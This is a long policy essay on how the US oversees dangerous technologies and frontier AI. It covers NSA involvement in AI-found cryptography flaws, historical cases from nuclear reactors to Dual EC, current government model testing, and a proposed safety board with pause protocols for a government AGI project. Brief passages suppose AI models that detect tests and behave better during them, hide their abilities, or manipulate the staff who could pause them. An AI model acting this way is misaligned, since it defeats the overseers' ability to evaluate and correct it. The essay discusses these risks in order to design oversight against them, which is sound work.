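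The *New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, says Google's research had also nearly stopped in November. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October. All this comes from anonymous sources, and VandeHei could not establish that every lab had complied.

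The two companies responded with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly reported them to the government, and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not mention a request to pause, but they agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

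The secrecy had a respectable purpose, since security researchers often keep a flaw quiet while others prepare a fix. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work because encryption is a special case. Part of the secrecy ended fairly soon, when the NSA publicly urged organizations on December 2 to move to the new standards at once, earlier than even the companies had expected. VandeHei calls the government's handling smart and proactive.

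Outsiders still had trouble judging the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious it was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Releasing more detail might have calmed people or helped attackers, and only those who had seen the findings could tell which.

The NSA is considering more permanent rules, according to Geo News. AI company staff might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the agency might get a first look at any important code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Another objection is that the pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while Chinese models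 are, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap holds for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead it was meant to protect. The security expert Christopher Soghoian says nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math" and expects foreign companies to do the research anyway.

A first look would matter more at the NSA than at most agencies, because the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. It has used secret knowledge for both purposes. In the 1970s it helped IBM strengthen a national encryption standard against an attack the public did not yet know about, but it also favored a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by brute force. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had planted a weakness in a later standard for generating random numbers. There is no public evidence that it has exploited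 the AI labs' findings.

The NSA had to ask in this case because the companies owned the research. The companies could also publish a statement that partly disagreed with the agency, and some of their employees were willing to talk to reporters. If a government AGI project had found the same weaknesses, the government would have owned the findings from the start, and an employee who told a reporter about them could have gone to prison.

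## What happened when one agency built, used and reviewed a technology

An agency can be honest about a risk and still accept more of it than other people would want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that early use of a new system is worth 10 to the agency that built it, and that the agency would lose 1,000 in an accident. The agency gains on average if the chance of an accident is below 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 percent. But most of the victims would be outside the agency, and everyone's losses together would be 5,000, so the risk is worth taking only below 10 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2 percent. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the agency weighs a gain of 10 against an expected loss of 5 and goes ahead, while an outside reviewer who counts everyone's losses sees an expected loss of 25 and refuses.

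A rival's progress raises the value of early use. If early use is now worth 30, the agency will accept a risk of up to 3 percent. The reviewer's limit also rises, to 0.6 percent, so a reviewer who believes the news about the rival will approve the system it had refused. That news might also come from an intelligence agency that wants to use the system.

Outside reviewers can make the opposite mistake. A reviewer that is blamed for accidents but gets little credit for useful systems might value early use at only 1 and count an accident as a loss of 1,000. It would then refuse any accident risk above 0.1 percent and block some systems worth having.

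Speed is also easier to measure than safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who has several tasks and a limited willingness to work. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker moves effort to it from the others. Their main example is paying teachers for their students' test scores. The teachers may then neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it for the worker's attention.

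Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. Managers of an AI project can count the models deployed each month but not the accidents that careful testing prevented. The theory is therefore a reason to give the testing to people whose careers do not depend on deployment. But it describes workers with pay contracts, and people in a government agency with a strong professional culture might behave differently.

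### The Atomic Energy Commission's reactors

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, calls the agency's three jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Competition with the Soviet Union added to the pressure. Officials worried less about a shortage of electricity than about losing what one commissioner, Thomas Murray, called a "nuclear power race".

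In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he intended to attend the groundbreaking on August 8.

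The commissioners voted three to one on August 2 to issue a "conditional" construction permit, which required the company to answer the safety questions before it could run the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Murray voted against it, despite his warnings about the Soviet Union. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. In 1966, three years after the reactor started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

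Congress responded to the dispute in 1957 by giving the expert panel a basis in law, making the panel's reports public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. Congressional staff also considered a separate regulator but advised against it, mainly because they thought too few qualified people would want a purely regulatory job. A new AI regulator could also have trouble hiring qualified people.

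By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors much larger than any in operation. The AEC's experts realized that if the core of one of these reactors melted, it might break through the containment building. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which sends water into the core if a large pipe breaks. The AEC was building a test reactor to study such accidents, but it diverted money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor.

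In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small-scale tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. A real core was 12 feet long, and the model differed from a power station in other ways, so the tests could not show that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result. While the AEC wrote interim rules, it tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. It was then asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and bad news about reactor safety could have lost it that support.

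Walker, the official historian of the regulator that replaced the AEC, does not describe the AEC as reckless. Its regulators demanded backup equipment, made cautious assumptions about accidents and imposed requirements that the industry opposed. After 135 days of hearings, the final rules on emergency cooling differed only slightly from the interim ones. The AEC's conflict of interest mainly damaged the agency's credibility. Once the public learned that the AEC had hidden a bad result, people found it hard to believe even its sound judgments.

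Congress split the AEC in 1974, partly for reasons that had little to do with safety. After the Arab oil embargo, Nixon wanted an agency to concentrate on licensing reactors, and presumably do it faster. In a memorandum in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the budget office told President Ford that one major purpose was to separate the promotion of nuclear energy from its regulation, "a reform long sought by many groups". Publicly, Ford said in the White House's *Statement by the President on Signing the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) that the special hazards of nuclear fuel justified an "independent and technically competent regulatory agency". Few people objected by then, and the House approved the final bill by 372 votes to 1, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 976*.

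The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency opened on January 19, 1975. The budget office expected the research agency to have about $4.2 billion and the regulator about $140 million. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts how both the NRC and the Department of Energy, which absorbed the research agency in 1977, later survived attempts to dismantle them. The NRC (2014) itself says the split "led the way in ensuring credible oversight". A serious accident still occurred in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

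The NRC has recently become less independent. Geiger (2026) reports in *The transformation of the NRC* that President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, the first such dismissal in the agency's history. More than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff left that year. Congress had split promotion and regulation between separate agencies in 1974, but a 2024 law gave the NRC some responsibility for promotion again by telling it to help bring new nuclear technology into use as well as keep it safe. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says it "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment" but denies that this means cutting corners.

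### Safety devices for nuclear weapons

The 1974 law moved the AEC's weapons work to the new research agency, which continued to design and make warheads for the Pentagon, but it did not give nuclear weapons an outside regulator. A warhead has to explode whenever the president orders it and never at any other time. These aims can conflict, because each lock or switch that prevents an accident is also a part that might fail in a war.

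In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that lead to a nuclear explosion before a single low-voltage switch stopped it. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs also crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered plutonium.

In 1968 Carl Walske, who headed the committee that represented the Pentagon at the AEC, set safety standards for accidental explosions. The chance that a weapon would explode by accident could be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a crash or fire. Walske did not expect the standards to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop.

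Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, tried to work out how to meet them. They found that fire could affect a bomb's electronics unpredictably. Charred circuit boards, for example, could begin to conduct electricity. By the early 1970s they had a design that did not depend on predicting the course of an accident. An electrical barrier surrounded the parts that set off the bomb. The only way through was a "strong link", a switch that opened the path only after receiving a pattern of signals that an accident was extremely unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier was a "weak link", a part the bomb needed to explode. In a fire, the weak link would fail before the strong link could, so the bomb could no longer detonate.

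The Pentagon accepted these devices much more readily in new weapons than in old ones. Improving an old bomb took it out of service and used money that the armed forces wanted for newer weapons. No American bomb had caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and many of the old ones would eventually be retired anyway. The engineers replied that the older bombs did not meet the Pentagon's own standards and that the safety record was partly due to luck.

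Sandia could not order the armed forces to alter a weapon. In April 1974 Bob Peurifoy, who directed weapon development there, and Glenn Fowler, a vice president, took their concerns to Major General Ernest Graves at the AEC. Graves listened but took no action. Later that year Fowler repeated the warning in a letter about the safety of aircraft-delivered weapons "now in stockpile". Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reprints the letter. Over the next 15 years, Sandia briefed more than 5,000 people, using a burned circuit board as an exhibit.

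The first bombs with the new devices entered service in the late 1970s, but only about half of the stockpile had them by 1990. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles burned for about three hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. In June 1990, almost 16 years after Fowler's warning, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took missiles of that type off bombers on alert. He did so after the directors of the weapons laboratories had raised the problem with Congress and newspapers had reported it.

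The government did not ignore its safety engineers. In a history written for Sandia (2022), the engineer who led work on the new design recalls getting an Energy Department award for his contributions to safety shortly before he retired in 1985. The engineers also worked for laboratories that earned money by redesigning weapons. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper for a local group that monitored the Livermore laboratory, argues that the weapons due to remain in the stockpile were by then fully protected against accidental nuclear explosions, and that pursuing perfect safety would bring "large appropriations without clear results".

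According to Mello, part of the improvement came from retiring older weapons. The armed forces could therefore have solved much of the problem sooner by retiring some bombs, without paying to redesign them. They had set a demanding safety standard, but they also decided how long weapons that failed it could stay in service.

The standard was still useful because it gave the engineers a definite requirement to cite. Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia, explains that the design now supports claims of one-in-a-million and one-in-a-billion risks without underground nuclear tests. Nobody could establish risks that small by testing alone, because it would take millions of trials. The engineers instead rely on physical barriers whose behavior they can predict, and AI developers do not yet have an equivalent for a model's decisions.

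### Naval Reactors and the space shuttle

Naval Reactors is the best counterexample to the idea that one organization should not both build a dangerous technology and judge its safety. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. It designs and tests the reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers, trains their crews, sets the rules for running them and disposes of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no authority over it, although the Navy has asked the NRC to review and advise on new reactor designs.

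The main outside assessment of Naval Reactors came from the investigators of the accident that destroyed NASA's space shuttle Columbia and killed all seven astronauts in February 2003. They looked for organizations that managed similar dangers better. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the nuclear Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and its ships had traveled over 127 million miles on nuclear power.

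The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, and its record on reactor accidents does not show how a reactor can contribute to other disasters. A Navy inquiry concluded that flooding probably caused the loss of the Thresher in 1963. The reactor is thought to have shut down as designed, leaving the submarine without the power to reach the surface. Two months after the loss, the Navy started a separate program, SUBSAFE, to certify that submarines could withstand flooding.

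NASA and Naval Reactors both reviewed their own work, but they divided authority differently. NASA's shuttle managers were responsible for costs and schedules and also controlled engineering and safety work. Over 22 years, they had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They decided that the strike on Columbia was one too before any analysis was complete, and they declined to get pictures of the damage.

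In the Navy, the managers responsible for costs and schedules could not relax a safety requirement without approval from a separate group of engineers, who owned the requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this separation was crucial. Warwick, a reporter for Flight International, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority.

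NASA had already been told to make its safety staff more independent. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up an office, but safety staff at its centers still got most of their money from the programs they were checking. Government auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The Columbia board's chairman, Harold Gehman, did not want safety to depend on senior managers stepping in at the last moment. According to SpaceNews, he warned that the pressures of cost and schedule would return within a year or 18 months.

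Long terms for directors also helped the Navy. Admiral Rickover ran its reactor program for more than 30 years, and by the time of the board's report the director's term was at least eight years. Directors who serve that long will probably have to deal with the results of their own shortcuts. Long terms can also protect a bad director, so they work best when other people are free to object. Naval Reactors encouraged minority opinions, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for its weaknesses themselves. By 2003 the program had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the mistakes that led to the Challenger accident.

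The Navy also had a strong reason to avoid accidents. Submarine crews sleep near the reactor, and a serious accident could have led foreign ports to turn nuclear ships away. In the opening example, this would bring the agency's cost much closer to the full 5,000. Shared danger was not enough at NASA, though. Astronauts were aboard the shuttle, but they did not decide what to do about the foam.

The board also praised a more independent reviewer, the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets and certifies that they are ready to launch. It has no schedule or budget targets of its own. The rockets it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. That gap probably overstates the value of its reviews, because the commercial rockets may have differed in other ways.

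### The NSA and encryption standards

The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, and it has also helped set public encryption standards. A strong standard makes its protective work easier and its codebreaking harder. The agency now has a similar role in the government's testing of AI.

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, asked for a cipher that government offices and businesses could use for unclassified data. IBM offered one. The bureau had little expertise in codebreaking, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

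IBM's designers had discovered a method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. With enough pairs, those patterns reveal the key. The NSA already knew of the method and asked IBM to keep it secret. The agency also worked with IBM on the substitution tables that protect DES against the attack, though accounts differ on how much of the improvement came from the NSA. Many outsiders suspected that the unexplained tables hid a back door. When the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack around 1990, they found that DES resisted it unusually well.

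But the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, according to the agency's declassified history, and they compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed, a 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long, or more than a year and a half, and a 48-bit key about 13 minutes.

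These two choices look less contradictory if the NSA was trying to balance its two jobs. A mathematical flaw could have helped any clever opponent, including the Soviet Union. At first, only a government or a very large company could have afforded to try every possible 56-bit key. The NSA helped remove the weakness that others could most easily exploit and argued for one that favored the agency with the biggest computers. That advantage shrank as computers became cheaper, but many banks and companies kept using DES.

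A later case was worse. In 2006 the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approved four methods for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. One of them, Dual EC, came from the NSA and relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Anyone who had chosen the points in a certain way would know a secret number linking them, and could use it to predict all of the generator's later output, including the keys, from a small sample.

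Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but NIST kept the method. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm a back door. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual EC and later withdrew it. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept the secret number, but cryptographers widely believe it did.

An agency that leaves itself a back door into a widely used system may also be leaving one for others. In 2015 Juniper Networks found that someone had secretly changed the code in its firewalls, which used Dual EC. The intruders had replaced one of the algorithm's points with their own, which could have let them read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

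A separate civilian agency formally approved both standards, but it depended on the NSA's expertise and had trouble challenging the NSA's advice. In 2014, a panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could reject that advice when necessary. NIST had already used a better process to replace DES. From 1997 to 2000, it held a public competition in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs and anyone, including the NSA, could comment. It chose a design by two Belgians.

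### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

The table compares the cases on three features that could explain how they turned out. The answers are simplified, and the cases are too few and too different to show which feature mattered most.

| Case | Who would suffer from a failure? | Who could insist on safety? | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC reactors | Mostly the public | The commissioners, who also promoted reactors | Partly, more so after 1957 | Lost public trust, and Congress split the agency |
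| Older nuclear weapons | Crews and people nearby | The armed forces, which also used the weapons | Very little | No accidental nuclear explosion, but slow improvements |
| Naval Reactors | Crews, and people in ports | Engineers independent of cost and schedule | A little | No reactor accidents by 2003 |
| Space shuttle | Astronauts | Managers responsible for cost and schedule | Partly | Two shuttles lost |
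| DES | Its users, including government offices | The standards bureau, with NSA advice | Yes, but not the design reasons | Strong design with a short key |
| Dual EC | Its users | NIST, with NSA advice | Yes | Probable back door |

Projects run entirely by one organization did not always end badly, and involving a separate agency did not always help. The clearest difference between the cases is whether technically skilled people could delay the work without permission from those who needed it finished. Naval Reactors' engineers could, but Sandia's engineers, who understood the danger, had to persuade the weapons' owners. NIST had the authority to reject Dual EC but relied on the NSA for expertise.

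Outside scrutiny helped most where an agency gained from a weakness or had reason to hide one. Shumow and Ferguson could spot the problem with Dual EC because NIST had published the method, though NIST acted only after a leak. Weapon safety also improved faster once Congress and the press were involved. Naval Reactors did well with much less scrutiny, perhaps because its own people would be among the first harmed by a mistake. An agency that used AGI for cyberattacks or surveillance would have less reason to be careful, since most of the harm from an error could fall on people outside it.

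Congress could copy some of the Navy's arrangement for an AGI project by giving the technical director a long term, a separate budget and control over safety requirements, and by making the director answer to two departments. The Navy's experience would be harder to copy, because Naval Reactors spent decades improving one kind of machine and could learn from each reactor before building the next. AI models change much faster, so the director of an AGI project would often have to set the requirements for a new model before anyone knew how the last one had failed.

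## Who reviews frontier AI for the US government, and who could

No US agency has the standing authority over AI that the Navy's reactor engineers have over reactors. Several agencies test models, but the NSA, which has the most influence over testing, may also want to use the models it tests. The Commerce Department has a civilian testing center that could take over some of this work, though no law requires anyone to act on its findings.

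### The NSA's cyber benchmark

Government testing of commercial models currently follows an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps defend computer networks, 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides whether a model has passed the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model", after consulting other Pentagon officials, CISA, and the president's cyber and science advisers. The Commerce Department has a say in the test's design, but the director does not have to consult it about a particular model.

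A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help hospitals, banks and utilities fix their systems before attackers have the same tools. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

The test measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to deceive its users, would count as covered only if it was also good at hacking.

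The NSA breaks into foreign computers, so it will probably want any model that does well on its test. According to news reports, it was already using Anthropic's Mythos in April. Suppose a company lends the NSA a new model for 30 days, and in the first week the model finds a serious flaw in a common brand of router. If the NSA asks the company to delay the release, it may be worried that criminals will find the flaw, or it may want a few more weeks to use the flaw itself. Nobody outside the agency could easily tell which. The order lets companies set conditions on how the government uses their models, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may not insist on strict ones.

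The usual reply is that few others have the expertise. To judge whether a model's hacking ability is new, a tester has to know what the best human hackers can already do, and much of that is classified. A civilian tester might warn about a technique that spies have used for years. The NSA also has reason to be careful about public releases, since foreign hackers could use the same models against American networks. And the order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and get them fixed, so at least some of what the models find should help defenders.

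This is a good reason to have the NSA run the tests, but a weaker one to have its director make the decision. NSA specialists could report a model's capabilities to a civilian official, who would decide whether the model was dangerous. That official would also need some technical staff to check the NSA's reports. The NSA's advice on encryption standards went wrong partly because the civilian agency receiving it could not check it.

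The public cannot check the results either. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports on a September lawsuit over how little the agencies had disclosed about their model testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have evidence they can verify for AI's high-stakes outputs, rather than having to trust institutions. A classified benchmark makes verification difficult, but the government could publish how many models it had tested and how many it had asked companies to change.

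### How the military tests what it uses

The June 2 order covers models that companies plan to release. For AI that defense and intelligence agencies use themselves, the White House assigned the secretary of defense, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to write standard test methods. Under NSPM-11, they had until October 3, 2026, to send the methods to the president's science and cyber advisers, who review them before any publication. Some may stay classified.

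The memorandum rightly requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. But the two officials who write the tests lead organizations that will have to pass them. If a test delays a system that an intelligence agency badly wants, people who work for those who want the system can revise the test.

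NSPM-11 also replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had made the Commerce Department's testers the main government contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Testing was voluntary then too. The NSA handled classified cyber tests and the Department of Energy handled nuclear ones, so the government used the NSA's expertise without putting the NSA in charge.

Outside opinion on NSPM-11 was mixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the standard test methods and a planned test range for national security AI. But in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

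The Pentagon has an independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to test their own weapons rigorously. The director needs Senate confirmation, reports directly to the defense secretary and sends findings to Congress. A major weapons program cannot start operational tests until the director approves the test plan, or go into full production until those tests are complete and the director has reported on them. The director cannot veto a weapon that performs badly, but can make buying it embarrassing for the Pentagon by reporting the test results.

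In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from about 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of its work duplicated other testing or went beyond what the law required, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office now has roughly one person for every four or five of the more than 200 programs it oversees. Its legal duties did not change, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them. But Congress wrote those duties for systems such as missiles and ships. The office's strongest powers would not apply to a subscription to a commercial AI model if it never counted as a major weapons program, and it might not.

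Autonomous weapons have a separate procedure under a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. All three work at the Pentagon, and one is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the military need is urgent, the deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews, except for the legal review.

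NSPM-11 required Hegseth to issue a new version of the 2023 directive by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year. It called for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but did not specify whether the two rounds of approval should remain. Whether they remain matters much more than the wording about human judgment. So does the waiver for urgent needs, since almost any need can look urgent during a war. The 2023 directive also covers only weapons. If a model recommended targets and an officer approved each strike, the model would not need the senior review.

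### The Commerce Department's testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian alternative to the NSA. It began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under agreements with companies. It can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but it cannot keep the model off the market.

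CAISI also lacks a firm legal basis. A draft bill from June 2026 would have given it one, along with funding, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Another bill, from the office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal testers ask companies how much of their AI research is now done by AI without human review. CAISI may need a law to ask that question, even though a developer could answer it from its own records.

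According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, the Commerce Department has already "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The Institute for Law & AI takes no position on whether the restrictions on Fable were wise, but objects that the government seemed caught by surprise, used powers never designed for AI, and gave Anthropic no due process.

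So the government can block a commercial model if it is determined to, regardless of the June order's terms on licensing, but it has no procedure that a developer can predict or a court can easily review. Export law would also be a poor tool against a government project, because an agency that uses its own model within the US is not exporting anything.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of review in the two-page document:

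- Controls inside the company monitor each model's abilities and behavior during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord covers training as well as release, so it applies earlier than the June order's 30-day period. It also covers risks that the NSA's benchmark leaves out, including biological and chemical ones. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

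The White House has since become a little more insistent. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that its SI Force, apparently the agency Trump had announced as AI Force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

An outside evaluator's independence depends on how it is hired. Safety claims about AI still rely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators so that they depend less on the companies they judge. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, writes that people also doubt the science of testing itself. Even independent evaluators are of limited help if nobody knows which tests would reveal a dangerous model.

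A government AGI project could adopt the first three layers without much difficulty. The fourth has no obvious equivalent because a government agency has no board of directors, though Hastings-Woodhouse's design would create one.

### A board that has to say yes

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralized project.

| Feature | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Get warnings from technical staff to the project's leaders quickly |
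| Pause protocols | Let people stop training or use, and set conditions for starting again |
| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal authority over the riskiest steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work, and separately estimate how much risk remains |
| Geopolitics division | Follow rivals' progress and plan for threats, theft and internal power grabs |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries are keeping an AI treaty |
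| Automated research plan | Limit how much authority AI systems get over AI research |

The board is the most important of these. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead it, even though the military would value AGI, and wants its members to understand how AI could cause a catastrophe. She warns that a good publication record in machine learning is not enough. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would look for members at CAISI, at independent groups such as METR, which tests frontier models, and among the Pentagon's own testing experts.

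Hastings-Woodhouse compares the AGI board to two bodies that oversee nuclear work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members and inspects the Department of Energy's weapons sites. The department must let it in and answer its recommendations, but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, can make binding rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board to have similar binding power, and as much access to data centers, staff and information as the project's contractors have.

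The board would vote before training starts, after the main stage of training, before the project's own staff use the model, and whenever the model gets access to new systems or data. At each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. A model would need a supermajority to pass. On a five-member board with a two-thirds threshold, that would mean four votes, so any two members could block it.

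The default answer is therefore no. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes a framework with the opposite default. CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release but could not block it, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. Anyone who wanted weaker reviews could then get them by cutting CAISI's staff. If Congress cut the staff of Hastings-Woodhouse's board, the project would slow down instead, and its military customer would have a reason to ask Congress to restore the funding.

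Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could pause a training run, just as any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the line. A designated person would carry out the order, and would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, whoever ordered the pause would have to justify it to the audit and risk teams. A credible threat would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours, and only the board could end the pause or extend it for long.

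The president could also order a halt, for instance during a crisis with China. Hastings-Woodhouse does not give the president the power to restart training against the board's wishes, though a president who can dismiss the board's members may not need it.

She recognizes that a spy or an opponent of the project could abuse the right to pause, but the short first stage limits the damage. In an invented example where 500 people have this right and each raises one false alarm every 100 months, the project would have about five unnecessary pauses a month. If each lasted an hour, the project would lose less than 1 percent of its time. A stricter alternative would have staff request a pause from the audit or risk team. This would protect better against sabotage, but it would be worse if a model can become dangerous within minutes, which some researchers think is possible.

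For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying the NRC's process for differing professional opinions, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's complaint. Ideally the panel members know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal their decision. In the AGI project, the panel could come from the audit team. Contractors would need the same right to complain as government employees, since they might do much of the work.

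People will not use an official dissent channel if it can end their careers. Nobody has tested in court whether current whistleblower law protects those who use one. Contractors have protection for reporting that the public faces "a substantial and specific danger," but an engineer who thinks a model may be hiding its abilities can seldom show exactly what it will do or when. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who makes a disclosure they reasonably believe would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

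Her design relies on safety cases, but she concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete one for a model much more advanced than today's. Models may also detect tests and behave better during them than in normal use. A strict board might therefore have to stop the project for years, and she acknowledges that pauses are likely. The project's military sponsor might not accept a long pause, especially if it believed that China was still training. Pressure from the sponsor could lead the board to approve safety cases that only looked complete.

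The other difficulty is that, to keep the board from becoming too powerful, she confines it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic decisions to others. She admits that the line between the two is blurry. Connecting a model to an air defense network would give it access to a new system, which falls under the board's authority, but the Pentagon could call it a strategic decision. Congress would have to settle this in advance, probably by listing the kinds of access that always need a vote.

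### The three bills in Congress

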